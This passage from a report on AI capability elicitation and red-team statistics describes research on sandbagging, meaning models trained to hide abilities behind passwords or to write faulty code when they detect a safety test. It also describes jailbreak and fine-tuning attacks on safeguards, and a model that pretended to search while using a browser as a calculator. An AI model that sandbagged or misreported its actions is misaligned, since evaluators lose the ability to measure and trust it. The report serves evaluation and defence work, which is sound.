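| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 26 | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 22 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 28 | 14 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 6 | 17 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 6 | 6 |

The last two columns differ because a fault in the connection to Anthropic's web tool cut off some attempts, mostly in the two more elaborate scaffolds. Leaving those attempts out doubles the gap for Opus. Either choice is defensible, and Starace reports both.

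Before collecting data, Starace predicted that more capable models would depend less on the scaffold. This held for the three Claude models on the easier questions. On the harder ones, Opus, the most capable, had the largest elicitation gap, so testers can't count on the gap shrinking as models improve.

Gaps of this size can reverse a comparison between models. On the harder questions, Opus scored 84% in its best scaffold and 56% in its worst, while Gemini scored 86% and 69%. A tester who ran Opus in its best scaffold and Gemini in its worst would find Opus 15 points ahead, while a tester who did the reverse would find it 30 points behind.

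The scaffold's structure may not explain all of the 28 points, because ReAct also had different tools. It had a full web browser but no text editor, while the other two scaffolds had a search tool and an editor. For Opus, those two scaffolds had almost the same estimated advantage over ReAct, so the tools could account for much of the gap. Structure clearly mattered for Haiku, which solved only 23% of the easier questions with planner-then-executor and far more with Planner-Actor-Rater, which had the same tools. Starace also departed from the original plan by switching off every model's reasoning mode to save money. A scaffold that makes the model plan may partly replace the missing reasoning, so the gaps between scaffolds might be smaller with reasoning on.

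METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) found no statistically significant difference in performance between commercial coding agents and METR's own general-purpose scaffolds, despite the effort developers have put into the commercial agents. It ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Anthropic's Claude Code and in ReAct, and GPT-5 in OpenAI's Codex and in Triframe, where copies of the model propose several actions and vote on the best. When METR resampled the results many times, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%.

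The commercial agents Codex and Claude Code normally work with a person who checks in on them. In METR's tests, GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended its run by offering more help to a nonexistent user. Opus in Claude Code sometimes used up its limited queries by running a script that didn't print the answers. METR considered whether the agents had run out of tokens, but quadrupling Claude Code's budget to 32 million tokens barely changed the preliminary result.

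METR's finding is compatible with Starace's large gaps. METR paired each model with the in-house scaffold that seemed to suit it better, so it compared good scaffolds with each other, whereas Starace's ReAct was an unmodified default. A poor match between model and scaffold can apparently lower scores a lot, while replacing one good scaffold with another may change little. In an older comparison that Starace cites, going from low to high elicitation effort raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on a software benchmark from 33% to 62%.

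### Prompts

In a 2023 study cited by Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, small changes in prompt format moved the accuracy of some open models by up to 76 percentage points. Those were older models that were shown a few worked examples before answering, so the figure is no guide to current models.

Giving every model the same prompt doesn't make a comparison fair if the prompt suits only some of them. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies, therefore says testers may adapt the prompt and settings to each model if they want to know the most it can do. Its guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), still says they should score all models by the same rules.

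### Recovering abilities that a model hides

Testers who fail to bring out an ability normally can't tell whether the model lacks it. To get around this, researchers train models to hide a known ability and then test which methods recover it. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) describe models that perform well only when the prompt contains a password and otherwise imitate a much weaker model. Fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations often recovered the full ability without the password. It could also recover hidden abilities that the demonstrations didn't cover.

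*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) made the test harder by adding an opponent. One team at AISI prepared five versions of a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. Two were sandbagging, which means concealing an ability during a test, and underperformed on certain tests unless they saw a password. The other three were honest but had odd habits, such as using double negatives, to confuse the second team. That team had to find the sandbaggers. After 160 person-hours of reading transcripts, trying prompts and examining the models' internal signals, it classified one of the five models correctly. With another 80 hours and permission to fine-tune, it classified two correctly.

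Fine-tuning was much better at recovering abilities than at identifying the sandbaggers. A single correct demonstration from the relevant test restored the full performance of every sandbagging model. But it sometimes improved the honest models too, so a higher score after fine-tuning didn't prove that a model had been hiding anything. This doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know what a model can do.

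Demonstrations from other tests didn't work, unlike in Greenblatt and colleagues' study. The difference may be because Taylor and colleagues' opponents had trained their models to underperform on some tests and not others. Training the models not to refuse didn't work either. The experiment covers only a few models, all trained to respond to a password. Taylor and colleagues warn that a model that hid an ability for its own reasons might be harder to deal with.

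#### Why reinforcement learning can miss a hidden ability

Testers often have no demonstrations to train on, especially if the model is better at the task than they are. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem because the model learns from its own attempts. In a common version, called GRPO, the model makes a group of attempts at the same task, and each attempt gets a reward *R*. The training then strengthens or weakens each attempt according to its advantage:

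$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar{R}}{\sigma_R}$$

Here $\bar{R}$ is the group's average reward and $\sigma_R$ its standard deviation. If every attempt fails, all the rewards equal the average, and the training has nothing to strengthen. If a hidden ability appears in one attempt out of 10,000 and each group has eight attempts, fewer than one group in 1,000 will contain a success.

In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 14 billion parameters to write faulty code whenever it saw signs of a safety test, then tried to recover its ability. The model normally passed about 65% of the test cases, but only about 20% when it saw such a sign. Reinforcement learning recovered much of the ability if the training to hide it had been brief, but largely failed after longer training. Fine-tuning on good examples restored the ability in both cases, within about 80 and 100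 steps respectively. A smaller model had written those examples, so they didn't need to come from an equally capable one. In another experiment, 10 steps of fine-tuning with a set of 2,560 examples were enough.

*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) describes fine-tuning on demonstrations as a strong method for recovering hidden abilities, and the most widely used. But it can fail even when the model isn't being deceptive. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* points out that a model might do best with a strategy no human would use, so training it to imitate people could hold it back. The model might also need more examples than the testers have. The experiments with hidden abilities therefore support the fairly narrow conclusion that, when good examples of the task exist, a tester who relies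 on prompts alone or reinforcement learning alone can miss an ability that a little fine-tuning would reveal.

### When the attacker can fine-tune the model

Anyone who downloads a model's weights can train it further, and the developer can't monitor or stop them. The attack budget for such a model includes the number of fine-tuning steps, the amount and quality of the training data, and the number of training settings the attacker tries. A setting such as the learning rate, which controls how much the model changes at each step, can determine whether an attack works.

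Several research groups have tried to build safeguards that survive this kind of training. Qi, Wei and colleagues re-examined two such methods in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024). Small changes to the original attacks, such as a different random seed or training implementation, were enough to overturn claims of durability. An attacker with four learning rates, three random seeds and two datasets can try 24 combinations and keep the best result. Even a test that runs for thousands of steps may therefore provide little evidence of durability if it uses only one combination.

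Later work reports its budget more precisely. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed text related to biological threats from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of such text, over ten times as much as earlier safeguards had withstood.

This is a large budget by the field's standards, but it costs little money. Training takes roughly 6 FLOPs per parameter per token, or about 1.2 × 10^19 FLOPs here, which is less than a day on one high-end GPU. Collecting 300 million tokens of relevant text may well be harder for an attacker. The filtered models could also still use dangerous information from the prompt or a search tool, so a test without tools would have made this safeguard look stronger than it is.

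#### OpenAI's worst-case test

Before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI trained versions of them to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, to estimate what an attacker could do with them. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace et al., 2025) describes the training, which used reinforcement learning with web browsing for the biology tasks and a coding environment for capture-the-flag tasks. The resulting models did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" risk level in both fields. Compared with other open models, they might have raised biological capability slightly. OpenAI gave these results as part of its reason for releasing gpt-oss.

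The test assumed an attacker with expert staff, suitable training data, a lot of computing power and training software as good as OpenAI's own. Few criminals have all of these, so for most attackers the result probably overstates the risk at the time of release. But nobody can withdraw weights once they are public, and later attackers can combine them with better scaffolds and data than OpenAI had in 2025.

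Jang and colleagues used a similar set-up in one experiment, and their results suggest another weakness. If a model avoids successful attempts, reinforcement learning may leave its dangerous abilities hidden and falsely reassure the developer. Nothing indicates that gpt-oss did this. A developer could guard against it by adding some fine-tuning on demonstrations, which worked on Jang and colleagues' models even where reinforcement learning had failed.

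### How elicitation can overstate an ability

Trying many prompts on a test and reporting the best score exaggerates what a model can do. Suppose that a tester has 20 equally good prompts, and that with each of them the model has a 50% chance of solving any of 50 tasks. The scores will vary by luck, with a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points. The highest of 20 such scores is on average about 1.87 standard deviations above the true value:

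$$0.50 + 1.87\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{50}} \approx 0.63$$

The tester would report 63% for a model whose real success rate is 50%. This is close to p-hacking. Unlike the successful attacks in a jailbreak test, the extra 13 points don't reflect anything an attacker could use on new tasks. Tuning can also fit the prompt to quirks of the test, for example by adding a hint that happens to help with several questions.

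The usual remedy for tuning on the reported tasks is to develop the prompts and scaffold on one set of tasks and measure the result on another. The guidance from the International Network, which draws on AISI's protocol, recommends a three-way split. Testers explore by hand on a few tasks, such as two to five. They tune their prompts and settings on 70% to 80% of the tasks, then measure the final result once on the remaining, unseen 20% to 30%. The guidance calls tuning on the reported tasks one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.

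These percentages are only a rule of thumb, and they don't suit small tests. A quarter of a 71-task hacking suite like AISI's is about 18 tasks. If a model solved half of those, the margin of error would be about plus or minus 23 percentage points, which is larger than the bias in the invented example. Testers with few tasks may do better to tune on tasks from a different collection and keep the whole suite for the final result.

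In its checklist, UK AISI asks testers not only to separate the tasks but also to establish a baseline, run a pilot study, look for glaring failures, check that the model has the right tools, and exhaust the prompting techniques that might help. AISI researchers report both what worked and what didn't, so that colleagues don't repeat failed approaches. Norms for the more intuitive parts of the work are still evolving, which leaves testers considerable freedom.

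METR (2024) proposed a way to decide which failures testers should correct. It called a failure spurious if an easy fix for it would work on nearly any task. Examples are refusals and bugs that cut off the instructions. Testers could repair a spurious failure even during the final test, or count the run as a success. If the model misunderstood a difficult technical idea, testers could try to improve the model on the practice tasks, but they had to let a failure of this kind stand in the final test. METR based these categories on experience and hadn't yet tested them in a full evaluation.

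METR's rules deliberately favour higher scores. Testers could use their judgement about which runs to exclude or repeat, but not in a way that lowered the total. This suits a test meant to warn of danger, because a developer who wants to release a model gains from a low score, but it makes the result a worse estimate of everyday performance. To check for overfitting, METR advised testers to compare the practice and final scores. A much higher practice score probably means they fitted their methods to the practice tasks. METR also suggested running the whole procedure on a password-locked model, whose true ability the testers can look up.

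Fine-tuning can inflate a score in another way, by teaching the model something it couldn't do before. A single demonstration can't teach much, so a large improvement after one example probably reflects an ability the model already had. After thousands of examples, it is harder to tell whether the model already had the ability. The trained model is still relevant to the risk if attackers could obtain the same examples and computing power. Training on the test answers would make the score meaningless, and METR ruled it out.

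### What academic papers disclose

Readers can take elicitation into account only if researchers describe it. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) used a language model to examine 18,574 papers that tested AI models in medicine, law, programming, education, science and other fields, and obtained the full text of 4,766. Most of the papers are not safety tests, but policymakers may cite them as evidence of what AI can and can't do. The table shows how many papers stated each detail, among those to which it applied.

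| Detail | Share of full texts that stated it |
|---|---|
| Prompting strategy | 71.9% |
| Whether the model's reasoning mode was on | 21.2% |
| Date of the test | 18.4% |
| Whether the model had tools | 5.6% |
| All applicable settings | 1.2% |

Some papers don't identify the model version. Gringras and Salahshoor assigned 810 papers from 2025 to GPT-3.5 or an older model, but only 174 of these named GPT-3.5 or GPT-3. Most of the others gave only the name "ChatGPT", so Gringras and Salahshoor had to assume a version. Reporting may be better in leading journals. An earlier audit of 159 medical papers, cited in their paper, found that 96.9% gave the model version and 49.1% gave the exact prompt.

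Missing dates also make it hard to tell how outdated the tested models were. Gringras and Salahshoor used a general index of capability to measure how far each model trailed the best one available at the time. The median gap was 10.45 points. For comparison, Claude Opus 4.5 scores about 8 points higher on the index than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. For papers without a date, they assumed that the test took place 180 days before publication. Among the 746 papers that gave a usable date and tested a model scored on the index, the median gap was 3.52 points. Papers that give dates may differ from the rest in other ways, so neither figure clearly represents the whole literature.

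After correction for classification errors, 52.5% of the abstracts drew conclusions about AI in general instead of the model tested. The share of papers that disclosed all applicable settings rose from 0.6% in 2023 to only 3.0% in 2026.

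## What does a test that finds nothing prove?

Some safety tests find no harmful answers or successful attacks. This result is more reassuring when the system had many independent chances to fail and the test was likely to expose a failure if one existed.

### The rule of three

Suppose that a model gives harmful answers to a share *p* of all prompts of a certain kind, and that testers draw *n* of these prompts at random. The chance that they see no harmful answer is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest rate reasonably compatible with a clean result is the one that makes this chance 5%:

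$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a test finds no failures in *n* trials, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. This is called the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons who had not yet seen a disastrous complication in a procedure. The approximation works for samples larger than about 30.

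AdvBench, a widely used collection of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. A model that refuses all of them has an upper bound of 0.57% on its rate of harmful answers. With 100,000 prompts, the bound is 0.003%. At that rate, a model that received a million such requests a day would give 30 harmful answers.

The bound means that if the true rate were any higher, a clean result would have had less than a 5% chance. It does not mean that the model has a 95% probability of being safe. The bound is also a poor estimate of the rate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using such bounds as cautious estimates can backfire in later calculations. For example, a tester who multiplied 0.57% by a million requests would predict 5,700 harmful answers from a test that found none. The paper recommends starting from whatever else is known about the risk, which for an AI model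 might include results for similar models.

### How far a clean result moves the odds

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works out how much a clean result should change someone's mind. One hypothesis is that the harm rate has an unacceptable value, *p*~u~, and the other is that it has an acceptable value, *p*~s~, which is half as high in Kaur's examples. The likelihood ratio compares the chance of a clean result under the two hypotheses:

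$$\Lambda_0 = \left(\frac{1-p_u}{1-p_s}\right)^n$$

The new odds of the higher rate are the earlier odds multiplied by Λ₀. If Λ₀ were 1, we would learn nothing from the test. For rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, a clean result on 520 prompts has a 59% chance under the higher rate and a 77% chance under the lower one, so Λ₀ is 0.77. Someone who had thought the two rates equally likely would now give the higher one a 44% chance.

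The same clean result would cut the odds of a 1% rate, relative to a 0.5% rate, almost fourteenfold, and 138 clean prompts would be enough to halve them. The table gives the number of prompts that must all come back clean to reduce the odds of a given rate relative to half that rate.

| Higher rate | To a half | To a tenth | To a hundredth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 138 | 458 | 915 |
| 0.1% | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
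| 0.01% | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
| 0.001% | 138,629 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

Which column to use depends on the stakes. A regulator who starts from even odds that a model is unsafe, and who considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, should require the test to reduce those odds to a hundredth of their starting value.

Kaur calls the most that one result can move the odds, within a fixed budget, the evidential ceiling of a test. The ceiling also determines the smallest harm rate that a given budget can address. If *N* is the largest affordable number of prompts, τ the required factor and *r* the ratio of the acceptable rate to the unacceptable one, then:

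$$p_{\min} \approx \frac{-\ln \tau}{N(1-r)}$$

With 100,000 prompts, a factor of one half and *r* = 0.5, this is about 0.0014%, or one in 72,000. If the rate in question is lower, even a perfect score won't halve the odds. Nobody knows whether the true rates for help with chemical or biological weapons are that low. If they are, Kaur argues, developers should rely on other kinds of evidence, because no affordable benchmark would be large enough. Testing a rate against zero, instead of against half the rate, is less demanding but only halves the number of prompts.

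Kaur's claim that a clean result can outweigh an observed failure needs qualifying. At a 1% rate with 520 prompts, a clean result is 1.4 times as strong as evidence as a single harmful answer. But both results favour the lower rate, because a 1% rate would produce about five harmful answers and the lower rate two or three. A clean result outweighs a single harmful answer that favours the higher rate only when the higher rate is between about 0.13% and 0.27%.

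### When an adaptive attack fails

Kaur extends the argument to attackers who adapt. Let *q*₁ be the chance that an attack procedure succeeds against an unsafe system, and *q*₀ the chance that it succeeds against a safe one. The evidence from one failed attack, measured in bits, is:

$$\kappa = \log_2 \frac{1-q_0}{1-q_1}$$

Each bit of evidence for safety halves the odds that the system is unsafe. In Kaur's invented example, an attack campaign succeeds 90% of the time against unsafe systems and 10% of the time against safe ones. It fails nine times as often against safe systems, so one failed campaign gives log₂ 9, or about 3.17, bits. Testers would need about 4,400 harmless answers to fixed prompts to get as much evidence, if unsafe systems answered harmfully 0.1% of the time and safe ones 0.05%.

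An attack that breaks nearly everything is much less useful for this purpose. If a campaign succeeds 90% of the time against both safe and unsafe systems, its failure gives zero bits. If it succeeds 90% of the time against unsafe systems and 85% against safe ones, five failed campaigns together give 2.92 bits, less than one failure of the campaign that discriminates well. A success is also weak evidence, raising the odds that the system is unsafe by only 6%, compared with ninefold for the better campaign. The search attack that Nasr and colleagues ran against published defences was very good at proving that they could be broken, but an attack that strong can do little to distinguish an adequate defence from a poor one.

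This assumes that a system is "safe" if the attackers it will really face pose an acceptable risk. A test attack stronger than theirs can still succeed against a safe system. If "safe" meant unbreakable, *q*₀ would be zero and any successful attack would prove the system unsafe.

A whole campaign counts as one trial, even if an expert sends 100 messages, each shaped by the last reply. To run a second trial, the testers have to start again with a different person or random seed and no shared notes. Kaur considers miscounting trials the most likely way for evaluators to misuse the method in their own favour.

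The rule of three applies to campaigns too. If ten independent campaigns fail, the exact 95% upper bound on the chance that the next one succeeds is 26%. None of the roughly 183 active participants in Anthropic's first bounty found a universal jailbreak. If they worked independently, the 95% upper bound on the share of similar people who would succeed with similar effort is 1.6%, or about 160 out of 10,000.

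#### Estimating the success rates of a new attack

A new attack has no past results, so testers have to measure *q*₁ with a positive control, which means running the attack on a model they know is unsafe. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their attacks succeed against them.

A small control leaves a lot of uncertainty about the attack's success rate. If an attack succeeds in all five runs against the known-unsafe model, the 95% lower bound on that rate is only 55%. At that bound, and with *q*₀ at 10%, a later failure gives just one bit of evidence for safety, whereas a true rate of 100% would make it conclusive. The control model may also be easier to break than an unsafe model with better safeguards, or the target may behave better because it recognises the test. In both cases, the measured *q*₁ is too high and the failure is weaker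 evidence than the formula suggests.

Measuring *q*₀ is harder still, because testers need a system they already have reason to consider acceptable. If they can only put an upper limit on *q*₀, using that limit gives a cautious estimate of the evidence's strength.

### Prompts that resemble one another

The calculations for fixed prompts assume independent trials, but many benchmarks contain groups of prompts written from the same template. A model that refuses one of them will probably refuse the rest. The usual correction divides the number of prompts by the design effect, where *m* is the average group size and ρ the correlation within groups:

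$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

With groups of 25 and a correlation of 0.1 within each group, 520 prompts provide about as much information as 153 independent ones, so the upper bound rises from 0.57% to roughly 2%. Kaur treats this as a rough guide and recommends a statistical model of the groups for the final figure.

Failures can also cluster on particular inputs. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested three small models on school mathematics problems, using about 100,000 versions of each template with different names and numbers. On one template, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b made 82% of its errors when the problem contained the fraction 2/7. For each of the other two models, a single value also accounted for most of the errors on a template (81% and 86%). Harmful answers could well cluster in the same way, although these problems were not attacks.

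If testers draw prompts at random from the full range, the rule of three still holds for the average failure rate, but that average doesn't show the weak spot. Testers who write 520 prompts themselves and never use 2/7 learn nothing about it from a clean result.

Whether a test finds a failure can depend even on how a harmful request is worded. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had a language model rephrase 309 requests 25 ways each, without trying to get past the safeguards. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Microsoft's Phi-4 was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the most successful rephrasing. A tester who sent the original 10,000 times would have had less than a 1% chance of seeing a failure.

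### Attackers who choose the worst prompt

A test that finds no failures on randomly drawn prompts puts an upper bound on the failure rate only for prompts drawn the same way. If one prompt in ten million causes a failure, random testing will almost certainly miss it, but an attacker who finds it can use it every time.

Kaur found that prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench were more than three times as similar to one another as to 9,089 real user messages. A clean score on these prompts is therefore weak evidence about ordinary use. The prompts might still resemble real attacks, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

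Searching for the worst prompt finds failures that random draws miss, but it normally doesn't show how common they are. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, combine search with random sampling. They draw prompts from a fixed random distribution, keep those with the worst results, generate variations that do at least as badly, and repeat. If two rounds each keep the worst tenth, and 30% of the final prompts cross the danger threshold, the estimated failure rate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3, or 0.3%.

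Eshra and colleagues tested the method on answers that run far too long or repeat themselves, not on harmful content, and needed as few as 200 evaluations. Their prompts come from random points in another model's vocabulary space, so few users would type them. The researchers therefore present the rates as a way to compare models under identical conditions, not as forecasts of what will happen in use. An attacker who chooses prompts deliberately isn't drawing from this distribution either.

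### Forecasting failures that the test did not see

A test that finds no failures can still show how close the system came to failing. Software testers have to interpret this kind of result when a fuzzer, a program that feeds automatically generated inputs to other software, runs for a day without causing a crash. In *STADS* (2018), Böhme proposes estimating the chance that the next input will make the software do something new. The Good-Turing estimator is one way to do this. It divides the number of behaviours seen exactly once by the number of inputs, so if 50 behaviours have appeared once in 10,000 inputs, the chance of a new one is about 0.5%. Red teams could keep a similar count of new kinds of partial success, although the estimate would apply only to the kind of attack they had been running.

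#### Extending the risk of the worst queries

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, most of them at Anthropic, estimate how likely each test query is to produce a harmful answer, even if it has not produced one yet. Let *Q*(*n*) be the probability that only one query in *n* exceeds. They found that it often follows a regular curve:

$$-\log Q(n) \approx c\,n^{-s}$$

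The constants *c* and *s* come from the ten riskiest queries in the test. Unlike the similar curve for repeated attempts at one request, this one extends to new queries. Suppose the riskiest query in 100 gets a harmful answer once in a million tries (10⁻⁶), and the riskiest in 1,000 gets one once in 10,000 tries (10⁻⁴). The size of the exponent falls from 6 to 4, or by a third, and the curve assumes the same fall with each further tenfold increase in queries. The forecast for the riskiest query in 100,000 is then about 1.7%.

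Jones and colleagues tested this on requests about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, mostly by measuring the probability of one specific harmful sentence. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. Of the misuse forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten.

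The average error was much larger, at 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50). If this average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Most of the probabilities were tiny, so even these misses were small in absolute terms. In a smaller and more realistic test, which sampled complete answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the average error was a factor of about 1.5.

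The method assumes that later queries come from the same distribution as the test queries and that attackers don't adapt. It can show a developer that 100,000 more attempts of the same kind will probably succeed, but it can't predict a new kind of attack.

#### Sampling from a less safe copy

Measuring such small probabilities by repetition takes many samples. Angell and colleagues alter the internal signals of a copy of the model to make it less likely to refuse. They sample answers from the copy, then weight each harmful answer by how likely the original model was to write it, relative to the copy. If the copy is 1,000 times as likely as the original to write an answer, that answer counts as one thousandth. With 500 samples, they could estimate harm rates of around one in 10,000.

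Angell and colleagues also predicted the highest risk among unseen queries fairly accurately. But the test set and the unseen set came from randomly splitting one pool of rephrasings, so the two sets probably shared many underlying requests. The method needs the model's weights, and Angell and colleagues tried it only on small open models.

Kim and colleagues use a related method that learns which inputs cause failures and samples those more often. It reduced the number of model runs by a factor of up to 156, but it needs some failures to learn from. They left out combinations of model and template that produced too few failures, and a clean test also produces too few.

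#### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI tried using real user conversations to forecast how often a new model would misbehave. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took conversations with an earlier model, had a new model write the next reply, and counted cases of 20 kinds of bad behaviour. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the forecasts were off by a median factor of 1.5. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was 21 times too low, with 1.7 cases predicted per 100,000 replies and 35.2 observed. Overall, the forecasts were no better than assuming the new model would misbehave as often as the last one, but they usually did better where the rate had changed a lot.

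Williams and colleagues also tested a null result with a stated threshold. They predicted that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would reach 0.003% of ChatGPT traffic, and their audit after release found none. To show that the audit could detect such behaviour, they applied it to an earlier model, GPT-5.1. The audit would have caught that model using a web browser as a calculator while pretending to search. They call this limited evidence because it involves only one fairly common behaviour.

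OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. If a catastrophic failure happens once in ten million conversations, a sample of one million has about a 10% chance of containing one. The conversations come mostly from ordinary users, so OpenAI still considers red teaming necessary.

### What a null result has to state

When a study reports no harm, the medical guide *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises reviewers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for it, and how many patients they studied and for how long. AI testers can show how thoroughly they looked by reporting the judge's recall and the result of a positive control. If the judge misses a quarter of harmful answers, the upper bound for 520 clean prompts rises from 0.57% to about 0.77%.

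Answering the second question requires an exact count of independent trials and a statement of what counts as a trial. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported problems with 4 of 328 prompts. Anthropic had sampled five answers per prompt, or 1,640 in total, but did not report how many were harmful. Readers can therefore calculate a failure rate per prompt but not per answer, which is what users receive. In nine public documents from AI developers, Kaur found only one result that gave the exact numerator and denominator of a harm rate, and none that described how strongly the trials were correlated.

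Testers also need to name the kind of prompt or attacker the result covers, and the smallest failure rate the test could have detected. Suppose 3,000 independent prompts, drawn at random from a described collection, produce no flagged answers, and the judge catches 80% of harmful answers. The testers can report an upper bound of about 0.125% on the failure rate for prompts of that kind. To claim that the system also resists people who are trying to break it, they would need to report how many separate attack campaigns failed, and how often the same procedure succeeded against systems known to be unsafe and against systems considered acceptable.

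## How strong an attacker should a test assume?

A test that finds nothing supports claims only about attackers who are no stronger than the testers. A safeguard that takes an expert 100 hours to break may be good enough against a bored teenager but not against a criminal group that can work on it for a month. Some researchers therefore want to put no limit on the attacker's strength, others want to measure the resources a successful attack takes, and others want testers to match the resources of the likely attackers, plus a margin.

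### No limit on the attacker

In 1883, the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works. Modern cryptographers try to show that a scheme withstands any attacker whose computing power is below a very high bound. Nasr and colleagues test language models in a similar way, assuming an attacker who knows the system's design and has plenty of computing power, so that the result measures the strength of the defence rather than the limits of a particular attacker.

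A developer who tests against the strongest attacker doesn't have to guess who will attack. A defence that survives that attacker will also survive weaker ones, and it will keep working if its design leaks or computing gets cheaper. This approach also guards against wishful thinking. Nasr and colleagues broke twelve defences, most of which had looked nearly perfect because they had been tested with weak attacks.

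A system can be secure if breaking it takes enough computation. Trying every possible 128-bit encryption key at a billion billion keys per second would take about ten trillion years, so even a thousand times as much computing power would make no practical difference. A defence that a cluster of GPUs can break in 24 hours offers no such protection. If each GPU rents for $3 an hour, using 100 of them for a day would cost $7,200, which many criminals could pay.

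In practice, every attack has a limit. Nasr and colleagues' search attack stopped after 800 queries per scenario, and another team might have chosen 100 or 10,000. An "unrestricted" attack therefore runs only as far as the testers' resources allow, and they still choose the limit. That choice matters little when the attack succeeds, but when it fails, readers need to know where it stopped.

Testing against an unrestricted attacker also does little to help a developer choose between models, because experts such as those at AISI have so far broken nearly all of them. This approach suits a research paper that claims a new defence works, or a model whose weights anyone can download. It is less useful for deciding whether a hosted model with monitoring is safe enough to release.

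### The cost of a successful attack

Ehghaghi and colleagues start from the fact that real attackers have limited resources and choose the attack with the best return. A flaw therefore matters in practice only if exploiting it is worth the cost. If an attack costs *C* and succeeds with probability *p*, and success is worth *V* to the attacker, the attack is profitable only when *pV* is greater than *C*. A developer can protect people by raising *C* as well as by lowering *p*. Ehghaghi and colleagues therefore think developers should aim to make attacks too expensive for realistic attackers rather than impossible.

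People already buy safes rated by how long they resist a specified attack. In the United States, a TL-30 rating means that the safe's door resisted testers with power tools for 30 minutes of working time. A bank that buys one knows that a burglar could eventually open it, and relies on an alarm to bring the police before then. Account monitoring could similarly help a chatbot's developer stop an attacker before they succeed.

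Measuring how much computation an attack needs also reveals differences that testers would miss if they checked only whether a model can be broken. Ehghaghi and colleagues tested Tulu 3, an open model, after each stage of its training. After the stage in which it learned from example answers, ready-made jailbreak templates worked on 50% of requests within ten steps. After the final stage, which rewarded answers that software could check, they worked on 90% and needed half as much computation to reach 50% risk.

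But none of these costs would deter anyone. GCG, the most compute-heavy attack in the study, took at most about ten hours on one graphics card for 200 requests. At $2 an hour, that is 10 cents per request, and a model 20 times as hard to break would cost $2 per request. The models in the study were small, and the best-defended systems cost far more to attack. Still, deterrence depends on the absolute cost, so a developer can't claim that a new model deters attackers just because it is several times harder to break than the last one.

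The cost of an attack also falls after the first success, because others can copy a published jailbreak for almost nothing. Someone who wants to cause mass casualties may value success so highly that no realistic cost would deter them. Cost is useful to measure, but a developer still needs to know which attackers it would stop.

### Matching the likely attacker

Testers can use a threat model to decide how strong an attacker to assume. If the worry is a lone amateur, they spend what a lone amateur could spend, and if it is a foreign intelligence service, they spend far more. This bases the size of the test on a danger that someone has described. It also avoids false alarms, which might lead a developer to withhold a useful model because of an attack that nobody could afford.

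Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, define a "novice" as someone with little or no experience in the relevant field and less than $30,000. With the same software as Timm and colleagues, and at the prices they estimated for finding a universal jailbreak, the novice could pay for more than 500 searches on Grok 4.5 or about 100 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The novice could also rent the hypothetical GPU cluster for four days.

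So even testers who assume a modest attacker have to try much harder than the testers in many published studies. Up to that attacker's level, they would do much the same work as testers who set no limit on attack strength. The two approaches lead to different verdicts when a safeguard withstands a $30,000 attack but fails against a $10 million one. Nasr and colleagues would call it broken, while a developer worried only about amateurs could accept it.

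The main weakness of this approach is that nobody has good data on what attackers can or will spend. The number of attackers matters too, because a large crowd is more likely than a small team to include someone who succeeds, and that person may publish the method. Testers who match the typical attacker will therefore underestimate the danger from the luckiest or most skilled one.

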